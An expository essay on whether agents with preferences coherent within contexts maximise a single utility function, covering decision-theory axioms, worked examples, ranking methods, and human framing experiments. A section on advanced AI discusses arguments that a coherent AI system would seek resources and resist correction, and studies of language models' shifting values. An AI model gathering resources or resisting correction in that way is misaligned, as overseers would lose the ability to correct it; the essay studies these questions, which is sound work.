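# Coherence within contexts and the pursuit of a single goal

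## What it means to be coherent in one context and not across them

Decision theory studies how an agent's preferences, beliefs and choices should fit together. In its standard account, a rational agent has one utility function, a single scale of value that covers every choice the agent faces. Real agents' choices often seem to follow one orderly pattern in one kind of situation and a different orderly pattern in another. Economists, philosophers and AI safety researchers have asked whether such an agent maximises a single utility function, or will come to do so.

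A bookkeeper who can trade her free Saturday hours for money may value them differently depending on where she plans her week. At her office, an hour is worth 20 pounds to her, so she accepts Saturday work at any rate above 20 pounds and pays up to 20 pounds to get an hour back. At her kitchen table, an hour is worth 60 pounds to her. Her choices are consistent in each place, but if a client offers 40 pounds for the same work in the same Saturday hour, she accepts at the office and refuses at home. Someone who dealt with her in both places could profit by buying an hour from her at the office and selling it back to her at home for more.

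Agness, Baseler and colleagues (2024), in *Valuing the Time of the Self-Employed*, found a gap of this kind among 332 farming households in western Kenya. One adult from each household stated the lowest wage they would take for casual labour, the most cash they would pay for a lottery ticket with a one-in-ten chance of winning an irrigation pump, and the most hours they would work for the same ticket. Dividing the cash by the hours gives an indirect value for an hour of labour, which should match the wage they asked for. Participants asked for about the market wage, but the indirect value was 40% of that. The researchers traced the distortion to trades that involved cash, since swaps of labour for goods showed none. The cue here is the type of trade, while for the bookkeeper it is the room she sits in.

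### Preference, utility and the four axioms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses "prefer" to mean judging one option more desirable or more worth choosing than another. A utility function assigns higher numbers to more preferred outcomes. If only the order matters, any numbers in the right order will do, but such numbers are useless for decisions under risk. For example, if one gamble gives even chances of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another gives even chances of 0 and 5, their averages are 3 and 2.5. Renumbering the best outcome from 5 to 10 keeps the order the same but raises the second gamble's average to 5, above the first's.

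In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to get numbers whose spacing means something. They used preferences over lotteries, that is, options that yield various outcomes with known probabilities. Say the bookkeeper likes a free Saturday best, a free morning next and no free time least. Give the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. If she is indifferent between a certain free morning and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of the whole day and a 1/4 chance of nothing, the free morning has a utility of 3/4. The expected utility of a lottery L is then the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes:

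EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + … + pₙu(Oₙ)

An expected-utility maximiser is an agent whose choices all maximise this quantity for one function u. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's result links such agents to four conditions, or axioms, on preferences over lotteries:

- Completeness: for any A and B, the agent finds A at least as good as B, or B at least as good as A, or both.
- Transitivity: if the agent finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, it finds A at least as good as C.
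- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, there is some mixture of A and C that the agent finds exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if the agent finds B at least as good as A, it still does so after someone mixes both with the same chance of the same third option.

According to the representation theorem, an agent's preferences over all the lotteries on a finite set of outcomes satisfy the four axioms if and only if some utility function exists whose expected value ranks the lotteries exactly as the agent does. That function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, like a temperature scale. The theorem therefore reduces a vast number of pairwise comparisons to one number per outcome. It doesn't limit what the agent may want or imply anything about how the agent makes its choices.

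It also applies to one set of preferences at a time. If the bookkeeper is neutral about risk, her office preferences maximise the expected value of m + 20h, where m is pounds and h is free Saturday hours. Her kitchen preferences maximise the expected value of m + 60h. Each set satisfies all four axioms. But if the options are only amounts of money and free time, no single function can represent both sets, because it would have to rank 40 pounds both above and below a free hour.

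### What a context is

In classical choice theory, as Dietrich and List (2016) describe it in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, a context is the menu of options open to the agent on some occasion, and a choice function picks one or more options from each menu. Dietrich and List widen this notion to include features of the surroundings, even the background music in a shop. In this wider sense, a context is a recurring kind of situation that an agent can recognise by cues such as the task, the wording, the setting or the options on offer. An agent has context-bound coherence when its preferences are consistent within each context but differ across contexts. The bookkeeper is coherent in this way, because only her exchange rate, meaning how much of one good she will give up for a unit of another, differs between contexts. At least on the surface, she lacks a global objective, a single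 standard of evaluation that governs her choices everywhere.

The qualification "on the surface" is needed because Dietrich and List identify two different ways for context to affect a choice. An agent may attend to different properties of the same options in different contexts, like a shopper who thinks about fat content in one shop and only about flavour in another. Or the agent may care about the context itself. In their example, borrowed from the economist Amartya Sen, a dinner guest never takes the largest slice of cake because that would be rude. The guest's choices look erratic as a ranking of slices, since the slice refused at one table may be chosen at the next, but they are consistent once politeness counts as part of what the guest wants.

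The bookkeeper could be either sort of agent. Perhaps being in the office makes her see Saturday as billable time, while being in the kitchen makes her see it as time with her children. Or perhaps she believes, wherever she is, that one should demand more money for family time when sitting at the family table, which would be an odd principle but a single one. In Dietrich and List's model, even the agent whose attention shifts has a fixed ranking of bundles of properties, and context only selects which properties count. Even with that fixed ranking, her exchange rate between money and hours can change from room to room.

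### Noise, changes of mind and new information

The simplest other cause of inconsistent-looking choices is randomness, which economists often model by letting the probability of choosing an option rise with its utility advantage. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) applies a standard model of this kind, Daniel McFadden's conditional logit, to AI systems that choose from menus. It distinguishes coherence about economic content from indifference to features with no economic relevance, and an agent can have the first without the second. A noisy bookkeeper would sometimes refuse 25 pounds at the office and sometimes accept 15, but the offer she accepts half the time would still be 20. A change of context would move the offer she accepts half the time.

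Researchers can tell the two apart by repeating the same question within each context and then comparing contexts. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* with five language models, the systems behind AI chatbots. The models chose between pairs of options either with no stated task or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The median shift in exchange rates between outcomes, such as lives in one region against lives in another, was a factor of 2.47. Across the experiments, the task made far more difference than rewording the question or changing the amount of randomness in the models' output. The shifts also had a consistent direction, which noise would not have produced. When the models ranked countries, all five moved towards the Global South in the video script and towards the Global North when they had no task.

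Mistakes are harder to rule out. An agent that cares about others but plans only one move ahead can look selfish in a game where the benefits of generosity come later. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) therefore estimated what language models value together with their tendencies to plan short, discount the future, repeat earlier moves and choose at random. Preferences measured with standard economic questionnaires did not consistently predict how the language models played three games about shared resources and public goods, but models of behaviour fitted to one game kept some predictive value in the others. Differences between settings therefore remained after allowing for error, although some patterns of behaviour carried over.

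When an agent changes its mind, its choices depend on when it makes them. If the bookkeeper has a child and from then on asks for 60 pounds wherever she is, her values have changed. Sending her back to the office will not restore her old rate, as it would every time if her preferences depended on context.

New information can change a person's choices without changing their values. An expected-utility maximiser who learns that Saturday's football match is off will sell the afternoon for less, because the probabilities have changed but the utilities have not. A change in holdings has a similar effect, since someone with one free hour left may reasonably ask more for it than for the first of ten. Agness and colleagues kept the stakes in their choices small relative to household budgets, so that the trades would not alter the value of money or time very much. In ordinary life, the effect of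 context is rarely so easy to separate from these other effects, because a cue can also be evidence. Sitting in the kitchen at nine in the evening may remind the bookkeeper how tired she will be by Saturday. A fair test is to give her the same facts in both rooms and see whether her prices still differ.

### Three questions that are easy to run together

Even if the gap remains, whether a single utility function describes all of the agent's choices depends heavily on how one describes the options. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates the dispute with three cars. Speed stands out when the agent compares A with B, safety when it compares B with C, and beauty when it compares A with C, so its preferences may be circular. The philosopher Larry Temkin sees no reason why transitivity should hold in such a case. John Broome replies that if the comparison changes how the agent perceives a car, the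 description of the car should include that change, and if it changes nothing, the circular preferences are unjustified. By Broome's method, "an hour sold from the office" and "an hour sold from the kitchen" can count as different outcomes, and one utility function then describes all of the bookkeeper's choices.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts that an agent can coherently trade fifteen blue balls for a red one on Tuesdays and only ten on other days, if it values red balls more on Tuesdays. But tailoring the description of an agent's values to its behaviour in this way has no natural stopping point. Grace recounts an argument by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah that even a creature that just twitches on the ground maximises a utility function, one that assigns 1 to whatever the creature in fact does and 0 to everything else. Because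 a function like this can be written for any behaviour, it doesn't help predict what an agent will do next.

An agent's behavior can fit a utility function that is not represented inside the agent and does not guide what it does. Grace imagines a software assistant that buys a gym membership for five dollars a week, upgrades to a seven-dollar one for the morning classes, then takes a one-dollar discount for going only in the evenings. An observer could invent a utility function that fits these choices. But if the assistant just wants its owner to have money and a good membership, and weighs the two differently in each comparison, it has a reason to revise its preferences that the invented function does not show.

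Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, show that a utility function can describe a model's choices accurately while giving little guidance to its behaviour in another context. They fitted utility functions to the choices of seven language models, and the functions correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices held out from the fitting. They then gave the models writing and translation tasks, framed as a competition in which the winning entry would trigger an outcome that the model had ranked high or low. Judges who did not know which entry was which preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is about chance. Work done after a plain exhortation to do well won 76.8% of its comparisons, so the models had room to improve. The experiment tests only one form of guidance, extra effort. Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier work in which models'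 preferences matched their advice on donations and what they refused to do.

The last question is whether the agent gathers resources, protects its goals from change and resists interruption, as theorists predict maximisers will. The answers to the other two questions don't settle this. The twitching creature has a utility function but gathers nothing. The bookkeeper may have no global objective, but she wants money both at the office and in the kitchen, so she has a reason to accumulate it in both places.

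### Why the answer matters for advanced AI

One familiar argument holds that a highly capable AI system will avoid wasteful inconsistency, so it will maximise a single utility function, and so it will seek resources and resist correction. The pseudonymous forum writer DragonGod (2023), in *Contra "Strong Coherence"*, doubts the middle step. DragonGod argues that people and animals do not maximise one fixed function, and that systems that emerge from deep learning probably will not either. Drawing on shard theory, an account of how learning forms values, DragonGod sees their values as context-dependent influences on decisions. Grace takes the more moderate position that an agent and its makers have an incentive to remove inconsistency, which makes goal-directed behaviour more likely but does not guarantee it. If context-bound coherence can survive in very capable systems, the case for expecting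 a single-minded maximiser has to rest on something besides coherence, such as the way developers train the system or the demands of long-range planning. Context-bound coherence would not make the system safe, however. Its developers would have to check its values in each context where it works, because good behaviour under one framing gives limited assurance about another, as Trhlik and colleagues warn.

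## When preferences from different contexts fit one utility function

Whether preferences from different contexts fit one utility function depends on the outcomes the contexts share. The bookkeeper faces the same options in her office and her kitchen, and her two rankings of them conflict. Most contexts overlap less. Someone who compares job offers in one setting and desserts in another may never face the same outcome in both, in which case one function can represent both sets of preferences.

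Suppose an agent satisfies the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms within each context c, so that some utility function u_c represents its preferences over lotteries there. The zero and unit of u_c are arbitrary. Any other utility function that represents the same preferences equals a·u_c + b for some b and some positive a (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). With a = 4 and b = 1, the bookkeeper's utilities of 0, 3/4 and 1 for no free time, a free morning and a free Saturday become 1, 4 and 5. So if a free morning has a utility of 3/4 in one context and 4 in another, that difference alone doesn't show that the preferences conflict.

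A single utility function u covers all the contexts exactly when one can choose a positive number a_c and a number b_c for each context so that

a_c·u_c(x) + b_c = a_d·u_d(x) + b_d

for every two contexts c and d and every outcome x that they share. To see why, suppose first that u exists. Its values on the outcomes of context c represent the agent's preferences there, so they must be a rescaling of u_c, and the rescalings for different contexts agree where they overlap because they are all pieces of u. Conversely, if the rescaled functions agree wherever they overlap, one can paste them together by giving each outcome the value on which its contexts agree.

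Whether preferences from two contexts fit one utility function depends partly on how many outcomes the contexts share. If they share one outcome or none, they always fit, since moving one scale up or down will match a single value. If they share two, they fit as long as the agent ranks those two the same way in both contexts. With three, the relative spacing of the utilities must match too. At the office, the bookkeeper's utility for a free morning might lie three quarters of the way from her utility for no free time to her utility for a free Saturday, while in the kitchen it lies only halfway. She would then rank the three outcomes the same way in both rooms, but no rescaling would make her utilities agree.

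### A loop that no two contexts reveal

Checking contexts two at a time is not enough. Imagine a fruit trader who deals in only two kinds of fruit at each of three places. At the market she is indifferent between 1 apple and 2 bananas, at the harbour between 1 banana and 2 cherries, and at the school between 1 apple and 3 cherries. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose she is neutral about risk and values each fruit in proportion to its quantity. An empty basket can have a utility of 0 everywhere, which settles the shifts and leaves only the units to choose. Her utilities are then:

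- Market: 2 × apples + 1 × bananas
- Harbour: 2 × bananas + 1 × cherries
- School: 3 × apples + 1 × cherries

Any two of her contexts fit one utility function. The market and the harbour share only bananas, which have a utility of 1 at the market and 2 at the harbour. Doubling the market scale makes the two agree, with an apple at 4, a banana at 2 and a cherry at 1. The harbour and the school already agree on cherries, which gives utilities of 3, 2 and 1 in the same order. Multiplying the market scale by 1.5 makes the market and the school agree on apples, which gives 3, 1.5 and 1.

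The three together do not fit one utility function. If the harbour scale stays fixed, the market scale must double for the values of bananas to agree, which puts an apple at 4. The school scale must stay the same for the values of cherries to agree, which leaves an apple at 3. Multiplying the school scale by 4/3 makes the apples agree, but it raises a cherry to 4/3, which no longer matches the harbour. Multiplying the harbour scale by 4/3 as well makes the cherries agree again, but then the bananas disagree. Rescaling only moves the 4/3 mismatch from one fruit to another. A partner who knows this can trade three cherries for an apple at the school, the apple for two bananas at the market, and the bananas for four cherries at the harbour.

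### Separating the consistent part from the cycles

The trader is closer to having one utility function than someone whose rates are random. In *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) offer a way to measure how close. They developed it mainly to rank things such as films from incomplete ratings, but they also apply it to exchange, where they look for a "universal equivalent". This is an abstract version of money that gives each good a price, so that every exchange rate is a ratio of two prices. When people can trade every pair of goods directly, such prices exist if and only if trading through three goods and back to the first never brings a gain or a loss. The trader fails this test because an apple fetches 2 × 2 = 4 cherries by way of bananas but 3 directly.

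Logarithms turn these products into sums. Let X_ij be the logarithm of the number of units of good j that trade for one unit of good i. Prices exist if each good has a score s, the logarithm of its price, such that X_ij = s_i − s_j for every pair. The scores would then cancel around any loop. For the trader's fruits they do not:

X_AB + X_BC + X_CA = log 2 + log 2 − log 3 = log(4/3) ≈ 0.29

Jiang and colleagues call this sum the curl of the triangle. They draw each good as a point and each compared pair as a line, and prove that any set of pairwise comparisons splits into three parts. The consistent part comes from a single score per good, the second part is made of cycles around triangles, and the third, which they call harmonic, sums to zero around every triangle but not around some longer loop. The parts are orthogonal, so their squared sizes add up to the squared size of the data. Ordinary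 least squares finds the consistent part by choosing the scores whose differences come closest to the observed comparisons.

For the trader, least squares spreads the discrepancy evenly over the three trades, changing each rate by a factor of the cube root of 4/3, or about 10%. The best-fitting prices are 1 for a cherry, 1.82 for a banana and 3.30 for an apple. The consistent part accounts for 98.7% of the sum of the squared logarithms of her rates, and the inconsistency around the triangle accounts for the other 1.3%. One utility function therefore predicts each of her rates fairly well, although none predicts them all exactly.

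Her harmonic part is zero because she trades every pair of fruits. Suppose instead that she never swaps apples for cherries. At the school she now trades 1 cherry for 2 dates, and at a fourth place, the station, 1 apple for 6 dates. An apple is worth 8 dates if she trades through bananas and cherries, so the loop fails by the same factor of 4/3. But she doesn't trade all three pairs among any three fruits, so the inconsistency is entirely harmonic and can't be found by checking triangles. Jiang and colleagues draw a similar case with six items, in which every triangle is consistent but the ring of six is not.

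Jiang and colleagues also prove that consistency on triangles guarantees consistency everywhere if the network of comparisons has no holes of this kind, and it has none if every pair has been compared. The guarantee requires numerical rates, not just knowledge of which item an agent prefers in each pair. In random networks, holes are common only when the density of comparisons is intermediate, and Jiang and colleagues expect them to be rare in film ratings. In the Netflix data they used, over 99% of the possible ratings were missing, but fewer than 0.22% of pairs of films lacked a viewer who had rated both. Holes may be more common in an agent's contexts, because goods that compete at work seldom compete at home, and a ring of contexts joined by a few shared goods can contain a harmonic cycle that checking triangles would miss.

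The type of cycle affects how reliable the overall scale is. When most of the inconsistency lies in cycles of three options, Jiang and colleagues consider the ranking unreliable between close neighbours but reliable between distant ones. For example, food lovers might have cyclic preferences among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, and among caviar, foie gras and truffles, while nearly all prefer the expensive group to the cheap one.

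The method would miss the bookkeeper's inconsistency because it first averages all the comparisons of a given pair. Her 20 and 60 pounds for an hour would become a single rate, about 35 pounds if one averages the logarithms, and with only two goods there is no cycle that could reveal the conflict. A researcher who wants to know whether preferences from different contexts fit together has to check for direct conflicts over the same pair before looking for cycles.

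### What choices reveal when the frame matters

Often an observer has less evidence than exchange rates and knows only which option a person chose from which menu. Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, model such choices with an extended choice function, which picks one option for every pair of a menu A and a frame f. They define a frame as observable information that affects the choice although it is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options, such as which option is the default, the order of a list or a deadline. In the case they study most closely, the person has a complete ranking of the options for each frame and chooses the highest-ranked option available. The person's preferences are then coherent within each frame, but the rankings don't include how strongly the person prefers one option to another.

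If the observer cannot see the frames, the record for each menu lists every option the person takes in at least one frame. Salant and Rubinstein work out when such a record looks like the choices of someone with a single ranking, in which x stands above y if the person takes x over y in every frame. If the person has one ranking per frame, it is enough that any option they sometimes take from menu A and sometimes take from menu B is also sometimes taken from the two menus combined. The resulting ranking is transitive but may leave some pairs unranked. A stronger condition makes the ranking complete. It requires that if the person sometimes takes x from A, and sometimes takes y from B, and y is also in A, then they sometimes take x from the combined menu.

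People who seem reasonable can fail even the weaker condition. Salant and Rubinstein imagine someone who picks the best option in a good mood and the worst in a bad one. Given three options, this person never takes the middle one, but they sometimes take it when it is paired with either of the others. No single ranking produces that pattern. Even when a ranking does exist, it may misrepresent the person. Someone who takes the first acceptable item on a list, and the last item if none is acceptable, will look indifferent among the acceptable ones, though they may care a good deal which they get.

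Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, use similar data to judge what makes a person better off. They count x as unambiguously chosen over y if the person never takes y when x is available, whatever the frame. The bookkeeper unambiguously chooses 70 pounds over a free hour, and a free hour over 10 pounds. Between 20 and 60 pounds her choices conflict, so they leave the options unranked. They prove that if each frame has its own utility function and every menu can occur in every frame, x is unambiguously chosen over y exactly when every function assigns x the higher value. Weighing the functions against each other, as in John Harsanyi's theorem on combining people's utilities, requires further assumptions. As the bookkeeper's two rates converge, the unranked range shrinks, leaving an ordinary preference.

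Bernheim and Rangel also prove that their relation is never circular, provided there is a choice for every finite menu. The fruit trader shows why they need this condition. She takes 10 apples over 19 bananas at the market, 19 bananas over 37 cherries at the harbour, and 37 cherries over 10 apples at the school. If those are her only menus, the relation is circular. If she is also offered all three baskets together and takes the apples, she has chosen apples with cherries available, so the relation no longer ranks the cherries above the apples and the circle is broken. The relation avoids circles by leaving conflicting choices unranked, and it can do so even for a person whose values have no unity at all. Whether it is a good guide to welfare is a separate dispute. *Decisions with Endogenous Frames*, for instance, argues against both models that frames themselves matter for a person's welfare.

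Another way to summarise such choices is to count the rankings needed to explain them. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, look for the smallest number of rankings for which every choice is the best option on its menu according to at least one ranking. If one ranking is enough, the choices are rational in the ordinary sense. Two are enough for Luce and Raiffa's example of a diner who picks chicken over steak but switches to steak when frog's legs are also on the menu, perhaps because they suggest a good kitchen.

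Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that some set of rankings can explain any choices. With N options, N rankings that each put a different option on top are enough, and a small refinement reduces the number to N − 1. The explanation is therefore informative only if it needs few rankings. As N grows, the share of possible choice patterns that need fewer than N − 1 rankings falls towards zero. A person whose choices fit two rankings is highly unusual among all the ways one could choose, and much closer to an ordinary maximiser than to someone who chooses arbitrarily.

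The number of rankings needed to explain someone's choices can still overstate how complex those choices are. A person who always takes the second-cheapest wine has one simple policy, but Kalai and colleagues show that describing it takes about log₂ N rankings for a list of N wines, or ten for a thousand wines. They also concede that the diner's two rankings are persuasive partly because it is so easy to say when each applies. More generally, an agent with two utility functions is predictable only if there is a discernible cue for when it switches between them.

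### Small worlds and changing awareness

So far the agent has had the same idea of an outcome in every context, but in practice people attend to different distinctions in different settings. The statistician Leonard Savage faced this difficulty in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), which extended expected utility to agents who supply their own probabilities. He treated an option as a rule that assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world. Ideally, the states cover everything that could influence the result, and the outcomes cover everything the agent cares about. Savage called this complete picture the grand world and the simplified pictures people actually use small worlds. A free Saturday is one outcome in the bookkeeper's small world but a gamble in the grand world, since it may be sunny or wet, restful or spent with a sick child. Savage saw that an agent could satisfy his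 axioms in a small world with probabilities that do not match those of the grand world, and he found no practical test to rule this out.

If each context is a small world, a single grand-world utility function might lie behind all of them. Dietrich (2018), in *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*, shows what that would take. An agent's utilities across contexts fit one function if it values every coarse outcome at the average utility of the finer outcomes it contains, using the same fine utilities and the same probabilities in every context. Dietrich doubts that many agents are like this, since it is hard to see how someone could evaluate details that they do not have in mind.

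In Dietrich's main theorem, the context, for example through its framing, determines which outcomes and states the agent distinguishes. Six axioms modelled on Savage's imply that the agent maximises expected utility within each context, and that its utilities for the outcomes shared by any two contexts differ only by a positive rescaling and a shift. The scales of any two contexts can therefore be chosen so that each shared outcome has the same utility in both, but Dietrich notes that this is not always possible for all contexts at once. In this model the agent's utilities have to change as well as its probabilities, whereas earlier models of changing awareness revised only the probabilities.

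A version of one of Dietrich's examples shows how this can happen without any trade or any change of ranking. An agent sorts results into four bands, poor, fair, good and excellent, but thinks of only three at a time and spaces those three equally in utility. Any two contexts fit together, because they share only two bands and rank them the same way. If poor is at 0 and fair is at 1, then good is at 2 when the agent thinks of poor, fair and good, and excellent is therefore at 3 when it thinks of fair, good and excellent. But when it thinks of poor, fair and excellent, excellent is at 2. The agent never reverses a preference between two bands. It lacks a single utility function only because the bands it has in mind affect the spacing.

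An agent whose utilities fit one function can still value things strangely. Dietrich points out that it may merge two outcomes into a coarser one and value the merged outcome above both of its parts. The joining condition allows this because the merged outcome counts as new, and the condition restricts an agent only where the same outcome occurs more than once.

### Whether every agent maximises something

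That feature makes the condition easy to satisfy by redescribing the outcomes. Suppose we count an apple at the market and an apple at the school as different outcomes, and do the same for everything else the trader handles. Her three contexts then have no outcomes in common, so any choice of scales satisfies the condition, and she maximises a single utility function after all.

Rohin Shah's argument about the twitching creature takes this to the extreme by letting an outcome be the entire history of what happens and what the agent does. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that any history of behaviour is then consistent with coherence, because the agent could have a utility function that rates that history above every other. Shah concludes that coherence does not by itself imply goal-directed behaviour. Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment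 on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, accepts that the argument is technically sound but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour.

The argument succeeds against anyone who hopes to get predictions from the representation theorem alone, but it is much weaker once there is an independent limit on what counts as a separate outcome. John Broome's limit, in *Weighing Goods* (1991), is that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The polite dinner guest's slices of cake count as different because taking one of them would be rude, which is a reason to refuse it. But if an hour of work brings the bookkeeper the same money and takes the same time from her children whichever room she agrees to it in, she has no reason to prefer one sale to the other. The two sales are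 then the same outcome, so her rates conflict.

Applying Broome's limit requires someone to decide which differences can justify a preference, but the axioms were attractive partly because they required no judgment about what an agent should want. Bernheim and Rangel propose a test that depends less on such judgments. They observe that if the description of each option included every feature of the decision, each option would occur in only one decision, and past choices would offer almost no guidance. So they ask what would change if someone else made the choice on the person's behalf. The colour of a car would stay the same, so it belongs to the outcome. The moment when the person makes up their mind would not carry over, so it belongs to the circumstances of choice. By this test, the room where the bookkeeper spends her Saturday is part of the outcome, while the room where she plans it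 is part of the circumstances. Bernheim and Rangel accept that analysts will sometimes draw the line in different places.

Someone who only wants to predict behaviour can be more permissive about adding context to the outcomes, because doing so sometimes yields new predictions. A function that values an hour at 20 pounds in the office and 60 in the kitchen has one extra number, and it predicts her response to offers she has never received. Shah's function needs a value for every history, and nobody can write those values down without already knowing what the agent will do. Whether the added context helps with prediction depends on how many distinctions it requires and whether one can state them before seeing the choices.

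The fruit trader's preferences fit one utility function if apples at the school count as a separate good from apples at the market. Her trades then no longer form a loop, and four values fit all of them: 1 for a cherry, 2 for a banana, 3 for a school apple and 4 for a market apple. If the school's apples are bruised, separating the two describes what she wants more accurately. If all the apples come from the same crate, Broome would count them as one good, and she would have no single utility function.

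## How human preferences change with framing and setting

For more than fifty years, psychologists and economists have tested whether real people's choices shift between contexts, as the bookkeeper's and the fruit trader's do. They do, sometimes a lot. Researchers still disagree about how often people have a good reason for the shift and how much their underlying preferences stay the same.

### The disease problem

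Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked university students to imagine that a disease was about to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and one with a 1/3 chance of saving everyone and a 2/3 chance of saving no one, and 72% took the certain programme. Another 155 students chose between the same two programmes described by the number of deaths. In the certain programme 400 people would die, and in the other there was a 1/3 chance that no one would die and a 2/3 chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group took the certain programme.

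An expected-utility maximiser could favour either programme, depending on how it values lives, but it would favour the same one under both descriptions. Each student saw only one description, so the experiment did not show any individual reversing their choice. But if the two groups were alike to begin with, at least half of the students would have chosen the certain programme under the first description and the gamble under the second, because the share choosing the certain programme was 72% in the first group and 22% in the second.

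Tversky and Kahneman explain the shift with prospect theory, which holds that people evaluate risky outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further unit of gain or loss matters less than the one before. Describing the outcomes as lives saved sets the reference point at 600 deaths, so 200 survivors are a gain. Describing them as deaths sets it at zero deaths, so 400 deaths are a loss. Raising each number to the power of 0.88, the typical exponent that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in later work, shows how this reverses the choice. Saving 200 people has a value of 106, while a 1/3 chance of saving 600 has a value of 93, so the certain programme is better. For losses, 400 certain deaths count as 195 and a 2/3 chance of 600 deaths counts as 186, so the gamble is better. The full theory also adjusts the probabilities, but the choice reverses here without that step.

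The effect also appeared in another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, in which one participant in ten played for real money. A group of 85 considered a game with a 25% chance of reaching a second stage. They chose in advance whether they would then take a sure $30 or an 80% chance of $45, and 74% chose the sure $30. Another 81 people were offered the same prizes and overall odds in a single stage, as a 25% chance of $30 or a 20% chance of $45. Only 42% of them chose the $30.

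Later researchers have repeated the disease problem many times and usually found a smaller effect. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues ran it with 6,271 people in 36 samples for *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014). The effect was statistically significant in 31 of the samples. It was about the same size online and in the laboratory, and in the United States and elsewhere. Cohen's d, a standard measure of the size of a difference, was 0.60, compared with 1.13 in the original study.

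The largest replication came out of a survey about COVID-19 in spring 2020. Rachev, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic*, analysed the answers of 88,181 people in 47 countries and found an effect of 0.69, which varied considerably between countries. Im and Chen analysed more than 100,000 people from the same survey and found a similar effect. In the raw data, reported in *COVIDiSTRESS Global Survey dataset on psychological and behavioural consequences*, 66.2% chose the certain programme when the question mentioned lives saved and 36.5% when it mentioned deaths. By the same arithmetic as before, the wording would have moved between about 30% and 63% of respondents from the certain programme to the gamble, so a substantial minority did not follow the usual pattern.

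Framing effects on everyday behaviour are harder to find. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, concludes that wording health messages in terms of gains or losses has little consistent influence on what people intend or do. Rachev and colleagues found that people who said they had done everything possible to limit the spread of the virus were as sensitive to the wording of the disease problem as others. This is weak evidence, because they measured behaviour with a single question about the respondent's own conduct, but it suggests that a frame can sway a one-off choice between unfamiliar options without affecting more settled habits.

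### Choosing a bet and pricing it

The disease problem compares groups, while a second line of research found contradictions in the preferences of individuals. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, gave 261 male undergraduates pairs of bets in which one bet was likelier to win and the other had a bigger prize. In one pair, the safer bet has a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and otherwise loses $1. The long shot has an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and otherwise loses $1.50. On average, the two bets are worth $3.86 and $3.85. The students first chose a bet from each pair and later put a price on each bet separately. Many chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the long shot. In the largest of the three experiments, 127 of 173 students did this every time they had chosen the safer bet.

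Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards for the odds and the possible loss. They don't adjust enough, so a big prize keeps the price too high. When choosing between bets, people have no such starting point and give more weight to the chance of winning. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic also found the pattern outside the university, among customers of a Las Vegas casino, including for bets that lose money on average.

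The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit these findings in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979). They listed possible flaws in the earlier experiments, such as weak incentives and people's habit of asking high prices as a bargaining tactic, and designed new experiments to remove them. When the 44 students on a flat fee chose the safer bet, they still put a higher price on the long shot 56% of the time. The 46 students who played for real did so 70% of the time. When students chose the long shot, they priced the safer bet higher no more than 13% of the time in either group.

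Random error might still account for some of this. Collins and James (2015) explain reversals by combining randomness in choice with the difference between the two kinds of question. They also recount that James Cox and Grether made reversals less common in 1996 by having people price the bets in repeated auctions, where they could learn from the results. Loomes and Pogrebna (2017) allowed for randomness in a very general way and found that people's choices were highly regular, and so were their valuations, but that the two tasks seemed to draw on different thought processes. This is an almost pure example of coherence within contexts, with the type of question as the cue.

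### Orderly prices from an arbitrary start

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) argued in *Coherent Arbitrariness* that people's valuations can be regular within a task without resting on a stable underlying value. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number into a price in dollars, said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then stated the most they would pay. Students with digits above the median offered 57% to 107% more than the rest, depending on the product. For a cordless keyboard, the fifth of students with the highest digits offered $56 on average, and the fifth with the lowest offered $16. But more than 95% of the students offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball, and more for the better-rated of two wines.

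In a second experiment, 132 students listened to an unpleasant noise through headphones. Some then considered whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, and others for 50 cents. When they later named their own prices for noises of 10, 30 and 60 seconds, the first group asked for about 40 cents on average and the second for about 60. Both groups asked for more when the noise lasted longer. Someone who watched only one session would see a person trading quiet for money at a steady rate, but that rate depended partly on the first price the person had happened to consider.

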